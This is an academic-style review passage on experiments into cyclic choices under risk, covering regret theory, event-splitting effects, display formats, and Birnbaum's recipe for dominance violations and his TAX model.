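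They randomly divided 200 people into two groups of 100 and gave each group a booklet of 20 choices. Fifteen of the choices came from five triples, and the other five tested dominance. Each person picked a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100, and opened it only at the end. A roll of a 20-sided die then decided which choice to play for real money. The booklet showed each choice as a grid, with one row per option and the ticket ranges along the top. For four of the five triples, all three choices were on the same sheet, and people could go back and change their answers, so a cycle was unlikely to come from forgetting an earlier answer.

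The table shows the number of people out of 100 who cycled in each direction, for six of the ten triples.

| Triple | A | B | C | Predicted cycle | Opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £18 at 30% | £8 at 60% | £4 for certain | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | £18 at 15% | £8 at 30% | £4 at 50% | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | £10 at 40%, otherwise £3 | £7.50 at 70%, otherwise £1 | £5 for certain | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | £16 at 40% | £9 at 60% | £4 for certain | 15 | 2 |
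| 7 | £16 at 20% | £9 at 30% | £4 at 50% | 13 | 9 |
| 10 | £15 at 18% | £7.50 at 27% | £7 at 33% | 13 | 11 |

The predicted cycle was more common than the opposite one in all ten triples, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Across 1,000 sets of three choices, people produced 169 predicted cycles and 35 opposite ones. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both and 72 not at all. If the two directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 98 to 19 would be below 1 in 10 trillion.

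This rules out error that is symmetric between the two cycles, but ordinary slips need not be symmetric. In the £18, £8 and £4 triple, the most common pattern was the transitive ranking C over B over A, shown by 42 people. Someone with this ranking needs only one slip, on A against C, to produce the predicted cycle. To produce the opposite cycle, she must slip on both other pairs. If she slips on each question one time in five, she shows the predicted cycle 12.8% of the time and the opposite cycle 3.2% of the time, although her true preferences are transitive. Loomes and colleagues concluded that random error could not explain their results, but their test does not exclude this kind of error. Each person answered each question only once, so the data cannot show how often people slipped.

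Some results also fit regret theory poorly. Triple 2 is triple 1 with every probability halved and the remaining tickets paying nothing under any option. This halves each of the three sums but leaves its sign unchanged, so regret theory predicts that each person would make the same choices in both triples. However, 17 people chose A over B in triple 1 and 30 did in triple 2. Between triples 6 and 7, which are related in the same way, the number rose from 22 to 36. Weaker preferences may have made people choose more erratically, but regret theory alone does not predict the change.

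Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, gave the £18, £8 and £4 triple to 80 people and found a similar imbalance, with 11 showing the predicted cycle and two showing the opposite one. He was mainly interested in a rival explanation, that B looks better against A because the grid lists B's £8 prize twice. The cycle would then be an event-splitting effect.

### Whether such cycles are rational

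In *Rational Choice* (1991), Sugden defended these cycles as reasonable. He started from David Hume's view that reason serves a person's desires and cannot condemn them. Regret is a feeling like any other, so a person may take it into account when choosing. Having B after turning down A is a different experience from having B after turning down C. A person who chooses B over A, C over B and A over C is therefore comparing six experiences in three separate pairs, and these comparisons are not obviously inconsistent.

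A natural objection is that the outcomes should include the regret. If "£8, having given up a chance of £18" counts as a different outcome from "£8, having given up £4", the choices no longer violate transitivity. Sugden replies that this preserves transitivity but gives up the theorem that makes it useful. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility, yield a utility function only if an experimenter can attach any outcome to any event and offer a choice between any two of the resulting options. Nobody can offer a choice between "B when the alternative was A" and "B when the alternative was C", because a person who faces that choice has neither A nor C as her alternative.

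Regret theory is harder to defend where it favours a dominated option. Let X pay £10, £20 and £30 in three equally likely events, while Y pays £20, £30 and £10 in the same events. Both options offer the same chances of the same prizes, but the sum for X over Y is one third of

Φ(30, 10) − Φ(20, 10) − Φ(30, 20),

which regret aversion makes positive. If Φ is continuous, a regret-averse person will still choose X after the experimenter adds a small enough bonus to each of Y's prizes. Y then dominates X in the stochastic sense, yet she gives up the bonus to avoid the event in which she would fall £20 short. Someone who accepts Hume's view can call this a fair price for avoiding regret. Someone who thinks that only the money should matter will call it a mistake, and the experiments cannot settle that disagreement.

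When pairwise preferences form a cycle, they also don't determine what a person should choose when all three options are available. Loomes and Sugden addressed this in 1987. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a form of the theory from axioms close to Savage's, dropping transitivity and strengthening some of the others. For larger sets of options, he let the preference between two of them depend on what else is available, so a ranking found in one set need not hold in another.

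### What is left to measure

Many researchers believed that numerical functions could not represent cyclic preferences at all. But Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, point out that in one common form of regret theory,

Φ(x, y) = Q(u(x) − u(y)),

u is still a cardinal utility. Q shows how much weight the person gives to a difference in utility, and regret aversion makes it curve upwards. In the worked example, u is x^0.8 and Q is the power of 1.5. The function u also ranks sure sums of money correctly, because more money always beats less.

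No utilities U(A), U(B) and U(C) for the three gambles can reproduce the worked cycle, even though u and Q together predict every choice in it. Pooling people's answers can hide such cycles. In the £18, £8 and £4 triple, 83 of the 100 people chose B over A, 67 chose C over B and 57 chose C over A. A researcher with only these totals would rank the options C, B, A without learning that 18 people had cycled.

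Regret also distorts the utilities that a standard procedure gives for money. The person in the bag example is indifferent between $5 and a 30% chance of $20, and between $10 and a 60% chance of $20. Under expected utility theory, $5 and $10 therefore have utilities of 0.3 and 0.6, so utility rises equally from $0 to $5 and from $5 to $10. If she instead follows regret theory with the power of 1.5, the same answers imply utilities of about 0.36 and 0.57, and the first increase is much larger than the second. Other elicitation designs can recover u without assuming that Q is a straight line.

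Baillon and colleagues used such a design to measure u for each of 54 students, then built each student a set of triples in which any regret aversion should have produced a cycle. They found few cycles and could not reject random error as the cause. This casts doubt on regret as an explanation of the 1991 cycles, because fitting the triples to each person should have made cycles easier to find.

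## Regret, event-splitting or display, 1992 to 2001

The rival explanation is based on how the 1991 booklets printed the choices. Each question had its own grid, with a new column wherever either option's prize changed, so the number of columns varied between questions. Humphrey redraws the three grids for the triple made up of a 30% chance of £18 (A), a 60% chance of £8 (B) and £4 for certain (C).

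| Question | Columns, by ticket number | Row for A | Row for B | Row for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1–30, 31–60, 61–100 | £18, £0, £0 | £8, £8, £0 | |
| B or C | 1–60, 61–100 | | £8, £0 | £4, £4 |
| A or C | 1–30, 31–100 | £18, £0 | | £4, £4 |

B's £8 appears twice when the alternative is A but only once when the alternative is C. If people give a prize more weight when they see it twice, B will look better against A than against C. That could produce the cycle regret theory predicts (B over A, C over B, A over C) in people who feel no regret. Loomes and colleagues wrote in 1991 that they knew of no other hypothesis that could explain their results. In *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, Starmer credits the idea that seeing a prize twice gives it more weight to Stephen Davies, who suggested it during a seminar at the University of East Anglia.

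### Deriving the cycle from separate weights

In the 1979 version of prospect theory, people would merge B's two £8 entries while editing. Humphrey drops the merging. In his version, which borrows a rule Starmer called post-combination, a person applies the weighting function w to each printed event separately and then adds up the results. B therefore has two values:

V(B, against A) = w(0.3)v(8) + w(0.3)v(8)

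V(B, against C) = w(0.6)v(8)

A is worth w(0.3)v(18) in both of its questions. C pays £4 on every ticket, so suppose that people recognise it as certain and value it at v(4) in both of its questions. The predicted cycle then requires three inequalities:

- B over A: w(0.3)v(8) + w(0.3)v(8) > w(0.3)v(18)
- C over B: v(4) > w(0.6)v(8)
- A over C: w(0.3)v(18) > v(4)

Adding them cancels the terms for A and C and leaves

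v(8)[w(0.3) + w(0.3) − w(0.6)] > 0.

The cycle is possible only if twice the weight for 0.3 is greater than the weight for 0.6. If it is, the opposite cycle is impossible, because that would require twice the weight for 0.3 to be no greater than the weight for 0.6. Event-splitting thus predicts cycles in the same direction as regret theory, so researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting cycles in each direction.

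Weighting curves fitted to ordinary choices between gambles easily meet the condition. The one that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

and their estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. This gives w(0.3) ≈ 0.32 and w(0.6) ≈ 0.47, so printing the £8 twice raises its total weight from about 0.47 to about 0.64. Tversky and Kahneman meant the curve for cumulative probabilities, where splitting an event changes nothing. Applying it to separate events only illustrates how large the effect could be.

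Suppose a person has these weights and values money at v(x) = x^0.8, the utility function from the regret example.

| Question | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3.21 | 3.36 | | B |
| B or C | | 2.50 | 3.03 | C |
| A or C | 3.21 | | 3.03 | A |

Her preferences cycle even though she values each gamble without looking at the other. If the experimenter redraws the grids so that the £8 always appears once, B is worth 2.50 in both questions that include it, and she ranks the options A, C, B. If the £8 always appears twice, B is worth 3.36 and she ranks them B, A, C. Either change removes the cycle and allows a utility function, but B moves from last in the first ranking to first in the second. A regret-averse person would cycle under all three layouts, because the tickets and prizes stay the same.

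The number of times A's £0 is printed also changes, from twice against B to once against C. Zeros add nothing to the sums above, but Humphrey points out that people may see a zero as a loss. The extra zero would then make A look worse against B, pushing choices in the same direction as the extra £8.

There are also several explanations for why listing an event a second time should add weight. Starmer mentions support theory, in which an event seems more likely when its description unpacks it into parts, and Kip Viscusi's theory that people distrust the stated probabilities and revise them. Unpacking would matter outside the laboratory, since a warning that lists several skin cancers, each with a small probability, may sound worse than a warning about skin cancer with the same total probability. *Probability learning, event-splitting effects and the economic theory of choice* (1999) reports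 some evidence for a simpler mechanism, in which the number of times people encounter a category of event affects how probable they come to think it is.

### Matrices, strips and moved prizes

Harless (1992), in *Actions versus Prospects*, compared matrix and strip displays. A matrix puts both options in one grid, so each column shows what they pay on the same tickets. A strip display gives each option its own bar, divided only where that option's prize changes. For the choice between A and B, A's bar has a line after ticket 30 and B's after ticket 60. According to Humphrey, Harless found evidence of regret with matrices but not with strips.

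Because both displays show the ticket numbers, a reader of the strips can work out that tickets 31–60 pay £8 under B and nothing under A, but a matrix puts those two amounts one above the other. Regret theory predicts the same choices from both displays, because the events and prizes are identical. Harless's result therefore suggests that people compare options event by event mainly when the display makes it easy. However, for gambles like A and B, a strip also shows the £8 once where a matrix shows it twice, so event-splitting could explain the same result.

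Tests of juxtaposition, meaning which prizes fall on the same tickets, had a similar flaw. In the earlier regret example, moving A's £18 to tickets 71–100 made the person switch from B to A. But the move also changes the grid's columns to 1–60, 61–70 and 71–100, so B's £8 now appears only once. In the weighting example, this lowers B's value from 3.36 to 2.50, below A's 3.21, so event-splitting predicts the same switch.

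In *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested for the two effects independently and concluded that the apparent juxtaposition effects in earlier experiments were largely event-splitting effects. Starmer cites a 1995 experiment by Humphrey as further evidence that an outcome carries more weight when its event is split, even though its total probability is unchanged. These results undermined much of the evidence that had seemed to favour regret theory, including evidence that Starmer and Sugden had helped to collect. The same problem has since arisen in tests of salience theory, which closely resembles regret theory. *Salience or event splitting* notes that recent tests of salience theory also changed the number of displayed events whenever they changed how the outcomes were correlated.

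Juxtaposition experiments compare answers to one question with the prizes arranged differently, whereas a cycle involves three questions. It was still possible that event-splitting explained the juxtaposition results and something else explained the cycles.

### Cycles with the listing held constant

Starmer and Sugden returned to the cycles with four experiments in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998). One of their displays used the same three columns in every question of a triple, so each option's row stayed the same. B's row, for example, read £8, £8, £0 whether the alternative was A or C. A person who weights each printed event separately then gives each option the same value in every question, so she can cycle only by mistake. They also used strips, which keep the listing constant by printing each prize once.

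For the £18, £8 and £4 triple, 12.2% of people showed the predicted cycle with the original matrix and 2.2% showed the opposite one. With the controlled matrix, the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%. Both imbalances were significant at the 5% level. With strips, the predicted cycle fell to about 9%. It fell further in a group of similar triples whose smallest prize was above zero, from around 19.5% with matrices to around 9% with strips. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting does not cause the cycles, and that matrix displays make them more frequent and more one-sided.

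The implications for regret theory were less clear. Humphrey interpreted the 1998 paper as favouring regret, but with some displays bringing it out more than others. Two years after the experiments, Starmer wrote that they allowed researchers to reject several explanations of the cycle, including regret theory's. The formal theory predicts the same choices in a matrix and a strip, so a difference between them counts against it. The looser idea that people cycle because they compare prizes within events remains possible, but it no longer has a formula for predicting how often they will cycle.

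The comparison between the two matrices is also less precise than it looks from the similar percentages. With 90 people facing each version, 12.2% is 11 people and 11.1% is ten. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points either way, so splitting could have caused most of the predicted cycles in the original display or none of them. Splitting cannot explain the imbalance that remained in the controlled matrix, but that imbalance was only ten people against three.

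Different people answered the two versions, and Humphrey also argued, in an unpublished 1998 manuscript, that the two groups were not alike. Comparing them question by question, he found a significant difference in how often they chose B over A, although both groups saw exactly the same grid for that question. He took the group with the controlled display to be more risk-averse. That fits poorly with his report that this group chose B less often, since B is the safer gamble. Still, a significant difference in either direction on an identical question is a reason for caution about the other comparisons.

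The remaining two questions were hard to interpret because greater risk aversion could also have affected the choices. Between B and C, both groups chose each option at the same rate. Event-splitting predicts more choices of B in the controlled matrix, where the £8 appears twice, but greater risk aversion could have offset this by moving people towards the certain £4. Between A and C, the number choosing C rose from 49 to 61 out of 90. Greater risk aversion predicts this rise, but so does event-splitting, because the controlled matrix prints the £4 three times instead of twice. Humphrey also made 30 comparisons between a matrix question and its strip counterpart. Sixteen showed a significant difference, 14 of them in the direction that event-splitting predicts. Event-splitting might therefore partly explain the lower rate of cycles in strips, which Starmer and Sugden attributed to the difficulty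 of comparing prizes.

### The same people under every layout

In a study published in 2001, Humphrey gave every layout to the same 80 people, which removed the problem of comparing groups that might differ. The participants, mainly social science undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, answered 60 questions on a computer in early 1998. At the end, each played one randomly chosen question for money, and the average payment was £8.72.

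Humphrey used three triples. One had the familiar prizes of £18, £8 and £4. Another kept the same chances but raised the prizes to £31.50, £14 and £7. The last offered £32 at 30%, £15 at 55% and £12.50 at 70%. It had no certain prize, so he could use it to check whether the cycle came from a special attraction to certainty. For example, a person might be drawn to the sure £4 over the £8 gamble, but sometimes give it up for the chance of £18.

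Each triple came in three layouts, which differed mainly in how they showed the middle gamble's prize. The first copied the 1991 booklets, showing the prize twice when the gamble was paired with A and once when it was paired with C. The second showed it twice in both questions, and the third showed it once in both. All questions used strips, and the computer randomised the order of the questions, which option was on top, and whether each display ran left to right or right to left. Unlike in the earlier experiments, every layout showed each gamble's £0 outcome only once, so an aversion to extra zeros could not produce the cycle.

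The table gives the number of people out of 80 who showed the predicted cycle, followed by the number who showed the opposite one.

| Prizes for A, B and C | Twice against A, once against C | Always twice | Always once |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 11 and 2 | 13 and 0 | 7 and 1 |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 14 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 14 and 2 | 6 and 0 | 8 and 2 |

Across the nine cases, 7.5% to 17.5% of people showed the predicted cycle and 0% to 2.5% showed the opposite one. The imbalance was significant at the 5% level in eight cases and just missed significance in the ninth. In six cases the listing of B's prize stayed constant, so event-splitting cannot have produced the imbalance there. The cycle also did not depend on a guaranteed prize or on low stakes. Between 13% and 14% of answers to each triple were cyclic, even though the second triple's gambles were worth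 75% more than the first's.

Across the three triples, the 1991 layout produced 39 predicted cycles, compared with 27 when the prize always appeared twice and 24 when it always appeared once. Splitting seems to have caused some of the cycles, and something else the rest. But for the £18 triple, a layout that controlled for splitting produced the most cycles, and the only significant difference between layouts in the experiment was the fall from 14 to six in the last row.

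All of these differences call for caution, because some entries in the 1998 discussion paper's table for the £32 triple must be wrong. The 1991 layout and the "always twice" layout had the same A–B question, and by Humphrey's account each person answered it only once, so the number choosing A over B should be identical under both. The table gives 23 for the 1991 layout and only five for the "always twice" layout. The excess of predicted over opposite cycles is safer evidence, because it appears in every cell, with 90 predicted cycles in total against seven opposite ones.

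Humphrey then looked for splitting effects in single questions by counting how many people changed their answer when he changed how the options were printed. For the £18 triple, merging B's two £8 entries in the A–B question should have moved people from B to A. Nine people moved that way and ten moved the other way. The clearest effect came from the £31.50 triple, where 18 people switched from C to B and three from B to C when he split the £14 prize in the B–C question. Of 21 such comparisons, two were significant, and both involved this question. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 at the 5% level, but 18 against three is too uneven to dismiss as chance.

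Humphrey called the general lack of splitting effects "somewhat of a mystery", given how reliably earlier experiments had found them. He suspected that an aversion to extra zeros had caused part of the earlier effects, in which case holding the number of zeros constant would have weakened them here. He tested this idea separately in *Are Event-Splitting Effects Actually Boundary Effects?* (2001), which again found splitting effects with the zeros controlled. This pointed to a liking for extra positive outcomes, but the effects did not appear consistently enough to rule out a role for the zeros in earlier results.

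The use of strips may also have mattered. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, used matrices in a preregistered online experiment with real payments. They found that a single split made people choose the option it favoured about 19.5 percentage points more often, and that each further split added less. They argue that the effect also depends on where the new events sit in the display. Humphrey's weak results are therefore poor evidence that event-splitting is rare, although they do show that people can cycle without much of it.

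### Measuring how hard it is to compare prizes

Because splitting appeared to be a minor cause, Humphrey asked whether the cycles depended on how easily people could compare prizes event by event, as Harless had suggested. He measured the difficulty of a question by counting the dividing lines in each option's strip that had no matching line in the other's. If A's prize changes after ticket 30 and B's changes after ticket 60, neither line has a match and the question scores two. A matrix scores zero because its lines run through both rows.

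Humphrey scored each layout by how hard it made the options to compare. For the £18 triple, the layout with single listings scored four over its three questions, and the other two layouts scored zero. The single listings also produced the fewest predicted cycles, seven compared with 11 and 13, as Harless's argument implies. The £31.50 triple had the same scores but fitted the argument less well, because a layout with no unmatched lines produced the fewest cycles. In the £32 triple, the layout that was easiest to compare produced the fewest cycles, which is the opposite of what the argument implies. Humphrey called the support for this kind of framing patchy and allowed that a better measure of difficulty might have given a clearer result.

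He nevertheless concluded, largely by elimination, that regret theory combined with this framing effect fitted the data best. Event-splitting could not explain cycles in layouts that held B's listing constant, while comparing prizes within events could explain the direction of the cycles and at least some of the differences between layouts. He was less sure that people felt anything like regret. Unless the rejected option was a sure sum, they would often never learn what it would have paid, so they had little to regret. They might instead have followed a rule of comparing prizes event by event, in which case regret theory's formula would describe their choices but not explain what caused them.

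That distinction affects what a researcher can recover from the choices. If the function Φ in regret theory describes a stable attitude to missing out on money, its curvature should carry over from one task to another. If Φ instead describes how a person reads tables, the same person may show strong regret aversion in a matrix display and much less in a strip display, and the utilities estimated along with Φ may change too.

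### A cycle that prospect theory predicts

Both explanations so far assume that people use one method throughout a triple. Prospect theory's editing step implies a different kind of cycle, in which people switch methods between questions, as in the earlier example of the two lottery tickets and $14 in cash.

Starmer recounts that John Quiggin, who devised a way of weighting cumulative probabilities that avoids such cycles, called this implication an "undesirable result". Starmer instead looked for the cycle, and *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* reports strong evidence that people do choose this way.

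The result does not fit well with the conclusion that splitting matters little. In the ticket example, the cycle depends on two small branches getting more combined weight than one branch with the same total chance, which is the condition that produces event-splitting effects. The cycle also depends on a rule that applies only when one option plainly beats another. Neither regret theory, which uses a single function, nor a theory that gives each gamble one fixed value contains such a rule. Starmer concluded that researchers should judge descriptive theories by how well they match what people do, not by whether they respect transitivity and dominance. In his assessment in 2000, no available theory could account for the known violations of dominance, the event-splitting effects and the cycles together.

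### Counting cycles is not enough

By 2001 it was well established that predicted cycles outnumbered opposite ones. This excess had appeared in data from several laboratories, in matrices and strips, with and without certain prizes, and with B's prize listed the same way throughout. Event-splitting was also real, but it could no longer explain all of the excess.

Nearly all the statistical evidence, however, came from the 1991 test of whether the two cycles were equally common. Ordinary slips can make them unequal when many people share the ranking C over B over A, as the earlier example showed. In Humphrey's £18 triple with single listings, 36 of the 80 people gave answers that fit this ranking. If 59 people truly had this ranking and slipped on each question 15% of the time, they alone would produce about 36 consistent sets of answers, six predicted cycles and one opposite cycle, close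 to the 36, seven and one that Humphrey observed.

This shows only that the test could not rule out slips as the cause of the cycles. Changing the layout does not solve the problem either. A harder display might make people slip more often, and a split prize might change how many people prefer B. Both effects could change the number of cycles even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

Humphrey collected some of the data needed to distinguish random slips from stable cyclic preferences by repeating two of the triples within the session, both in the 1991 layout. The £18 triple gave 11 predicted and two opposite cycles both times, while the £31.50 triple went from 14 predicted and no opposite cycles to 11 and one. He saw this as a sign that the cycles were not beginners' mistakes. But he reported only the totals, so readers cannot tell whether mostly the same people cycled both times, as would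 be expected from stable preferences, or mostly different people, as would be expected from random slips.

Later experimenters asked each person the same questions more than once and compared the answers. Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2010), in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, combined repeated choices with split and merged versions of each problem. Schmidt and Stolpe, in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, found no substantial or systematic cycles in choices about health once they allowed for errors.

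## Splitting branches and violations of dominance, 1992 to 2008

If people make mistakes on fewer than half of their answers, mistakes alone will not lead a majority to choose the wrong option, so a majority choice that contradicts a theory is strong evidence against it, even if each person answers only once. In 1986, 58% of one group chose the dominated marble lottery, which was too few to rule out guessing. In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Birnbaum designed gambles in which a clear majority chose the dominated option. The theory many economists then favoured implied that people merge branches, and Birnbaum found his gambles by working out where a failure to merge them would affect people's choices.

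### Weighting by rank

That theory was rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982 and Tversky and Kahneman built into cumulative prospect theory in 1992. The two theories are equivalent for gambles without losses. List a gamble's outcomes from best to worst, and let Pᵢ be the chance of winning outcome xᵢ or something better. The gamble's value is

U = u(x₁)W(P₁) + u(x₂)[W(P₂) − W(P₁)] + … + u(xₙ)[W(Pₙ) − W(Pₙ₋₁)].

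W rises from 0 to 1 as the chance rises from 0 to 1. A branch's weight is the amount it adds to W, so the weight depends on the branch's rank as well as its probability.

This removes the problem with the plain and split lottery tickets, which the 1979 theory valued at 13 and 15.92. The split ticket's $99 branch now gets a weight of only 0.05, the difference between the weights for a 10% chance (0.13) and a 5% chance (0.08). The split ticket is worth 0.08 × 100 + 0.05 × 99, or 12.95, which is less than 13. No gamble is valued above one that dominates it, because the dominating gamble offers at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level, and W never falls as that chance rises.

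The subtraction also means that merging branches changes nothing. Suppose two branches with probabilities p and q pay the same prize, and the chance of a better prize is P. Their combined weight is

[W(P + p) − W(P)] + [W(P + p + q) − W(P + p)] = W(P + p + q) − W(P),

which is the weight of a single branch with probability p + q. With the 1992 weighting curve, for example, two 10% chances of the top prize get weights of 0.186 and 0.075, and one 20% chance gets 0.261. Coalescing was a separate editing step in the 1979 theory, but here it is a theorem, whatever the shapes of u and W. An event-splitting effect therefore counts against every version of rank-dependent utility, provided that preferences are transitive.

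### Birnbaum's recipe

The recipe starts from a gamble with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Splitting the $96 branch into 85% and 5% branches and lowering the prize on the 5% branch to $90 makes a worse gamble. Splitting the $12 branch into two 5% branches and raising one of their prizes to $14 makes a better one. The better gamble dominates the starting gamble, which dominates the worse one.

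| Gamble | Merged form | Fully split form |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 90%: $96; 5%: $14; 5%: $12 | 85%: $96; 5%: $96; 5%: $14; 5%: $12 |
| Worse | 85%: $96; 5%: $90; 10%: $12 | 85%: $96; 5%: $90; 5%: $12; 5%: $12 |

In the split form, corresponding branches have equal probabilities, and the better gamble pays at least as much on each. In the merged form, the better gamble has two low prizes and one high one, while the worse has one low prize and two high ones.

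Birnbaum published the recipe in 1997 and predicted that most people would choose the worse gamble in its merged form. *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* (Birnbaum and Navarrete, 1998) tested the prediction on 100 undergraduates, using this pair and three others like it. Students chose the worse gamble 73% of the time in this pair and 70% of the time over all four. Forty-one students chose it every time, and nine never did. In 12 easier questions, the same students chose a plainly dominated gamble only 4% of the time, so carelessness is not a good explanation. When asked how much they would pay to have their preferred gamble instead of the other, they offered about $8 on average for the worse one.

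Bruner (2008) objected that evidence of this kind came from hypothetical questions, which give people no reason to answer truthfully. But Birnbaum and Navarrete describe a follow-up in which 31 students had a chance to play one of their choices for up to $220. They chose the worse gamble 76% of the time in the merged form. When the same students saw the $96 pair in split form, 29 chose the better gamble. Twenty-one switched to the better gamble when the branches were split, and nobody switched the other way.

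### Changing the display

People might still avoid the worse gamble if a display helped them add up the branches. *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles* (Birnbaum, 2004) reports four studies with 3,440 people that tried several displays. Each participant made 20 choices on a web page, and three participants in each study played one of their choices for up to $110. The choices included two pairs built from the recipe, each in both merged and split form. The table gives the percentage who chose the worse gamble, averaged over the two pairs and rounded.

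| Display | Merged | Fully split |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in text, lowest prize first | 60% | 10% |
| Pie charts | 66% | 10% |
| Number of tickets out of 100 | 69% | 10% |
| List of 20 equally likely prizes | 61% | 13% |
| The same list, with at most ten prizes on a line | 53% | 14% |
| Marbles, with matching colours in the two gambles | 75% | 15% |
| Marbles, with different colours | 74% | 17% |
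| Chance of winning each prize or more | 83% | 16% |

Across all the displays, people chose the worse gamble 64.3% of the time in the merged form and 12.2% in the split form. The merged rate was at least half in every display. The split was slight in the lists, where both versions printed all 20 prizes and differed only in where new lines began.

The marble displays separated two changes that Tversky and Kahneman had made together in 1986, one to the branches and one to the colours. With matching colours, a red marble paid $96 in both gambles and a white one $12, while a blue one paid $14 in the better gamble and $90 in the worse. If people compare prizes colour by colour, the blue marble should draw them to the worse gamble. Yet matching the colours changed the merged rate by only half a percentage point. This suggests that the split branches, more than the colours, made dominance easy to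 respect in the original marble lotteries.

The last display gave the chance of winning at least each prize, the quantity that W transforms, so a reader could see the dominance without adding probabilities. It produced more violations than ordinary text, which had a 62% violation rate in a comparison group. Some people may have read its lines as ordinary branches, in which case the worse gamble would seem to offer an 85% chance of $96 and a 90% chance of $90, against a 90% chance of $96 and a 95% chance of only $14.

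Merging can also reverse choices when neither gamble dominates. In one question, a safer gamble offered an 80% chance of $110 and 10% chances of $44 and $40. A riskier one offered the same 80% chance of $110 and 10% chances of $98 and $10. In each sample, between 60% and 78% of people chose the riskier gamble. If the shared $110 is lowered to $98 and the safer gamble's $44 to $40, equal outcomes can be merged. The safer gamble then offers an 80% chance of $98 and a 20% chance of $40, and the riskier one offers a 90% chance of $98 and a 10% chance of $10.

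Under rank-dependent utility, the first change lowers the utility of both gambles by the same amount, because the shared branch ranks first in each. The second change lowers only the safer gamble's utility, so anyone who chose the riskier gamble before should choose it again. But only 28% to 47% chose it. Birnbaum found such reversals in 47 of 48 new tests of this property and a similar one. No choice of u and W can reproduce these reversals, apart from random error.

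### Sharing attention among branches

Birnbaum's explanation is a configural-weight model, in which a branch's weight depends on the other branches listed with it. He favours the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model. In TAX, a gamble's value is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by the attention each branch gets. Each branch starts with attention p^0.7, where p is its probability, so small probabilities get more than their share. In a gamble with n branches, each branch then transfers 1/(n + 1) of its starting attention to each branch with a lower prize. Birnbaum set u(x) = x for prizes below $150.

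For the better gamble in merged form, the starting amounts of attention are 0.929 for the $96 branch and 0.123 each for the $14 and $12 branches. A quarter of the $96 branch's amount moves to each of the other two, and a quarter of the $14 branch's amount moves to the $12 branch. The table shows the resulting shares.

| Gamble, merged form | Highest prize | Middle prize | Lowest prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
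| Better | $96: 39.5% | $14: 27.6% | $12: 32.8% | 45.8 |
| Worse | $96: 36.7% | $90: 25.9% | $12: 37.3% | 63.1 |

The middle branch gets over a quarter of the attention in both gambles, although its probability is only 5%. The difference between its $14 payoff in one gamble and its $90 payoff in the other therefore has a large effect on their values. When the branches are fully split, the probabilities match, so attention is divided in the same way in both gambles. The better gamble is then worth 53.1 and the worse one 51.4.

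Humphrey's simpler rule of adding separate weights also favours the worse gamble in merged form if the weights come from the 1992 curve. But this rule implies that a branch common to two gambles cannot affect the choice between them. Birnbaum and Navarrete tested this with a safer gamble offering 10% chances of $44 and $40 and a riskier one offering 10% chances of $98 and $10. Both gambles paid $2 the remaining 80% of the time. Raising the $2 to $110 made 26 students switch to the riskier gamble and ten switch to the safer one. Over 27 such tests, there were 579 switches to the riskier gamble and 315 to the safer one. TAX predicts this imbalance, while cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 curve predicts the reverse.

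TAX also differs from the simpler rule in how splitting a branch affects a gamble's value. Because TAX takes an average, splitting the branch with the highest prize can raise the value, while splitting the one with the lowest prize can reduce it. Under a rule that adds separate weights, every split of a positive prize changes the value in the same direction.

TAX gives each gamble a single value, however, so it cannot explain cycles. Its value for the starting gamble is 58.1, so it predicts that people will prefer the worse gamble to the starting gamble, and the starting gamble to the better one. Birnbaum and Navarrete describe a study of 110 people, who chose the worse gamble over the better one 73.6% of the time. In about a third of those cases, the person respected dominance in both comparisons with the starting gamble, which completes a cycle. This resembles the cycle Starmer found, in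 which people avoid a dominated option only when they notice the dominance. Slips could also have produced some of these cycles.

The main effect does not require people to compare gambles. When they priced the gambles one at a time, they still gave higher average prices to the worse ones. Regret cannot easily explain this, because there was no second gamble to compare.

### Replies and tests since 2020

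Defenders of cumulative prospect theory have mostly accepted that splitting changes choices but questioned how much it matters. Tversky and Kahneman called their 1992 formula "unlikely to be accurate in detail". They suspected that weights depend on how a gamble is formulated and how many outcomes it has, but doubted that a more complicated theory would be worth the loss of predictive power. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, shares that view and argues that no better alternative exists.

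The recipe's gambles are also unusual. Birnbaum calculated that TAX predicts a violation of dominance in fewer than two of every 10,000 choices between randomly generated three-branch gambles. Other critics thought features of his test gambles might trigger special shortcuts. In *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, Birnbaum (2008) responded with new splitting tests in which the two gambles had nearly equal expected values. The rarity of such gambles is a reasonable defence for someone predicting ordinary choices, but a weaker one for someone measuring utility, because splitting can change a gamble's value without producing a violation of dominance.

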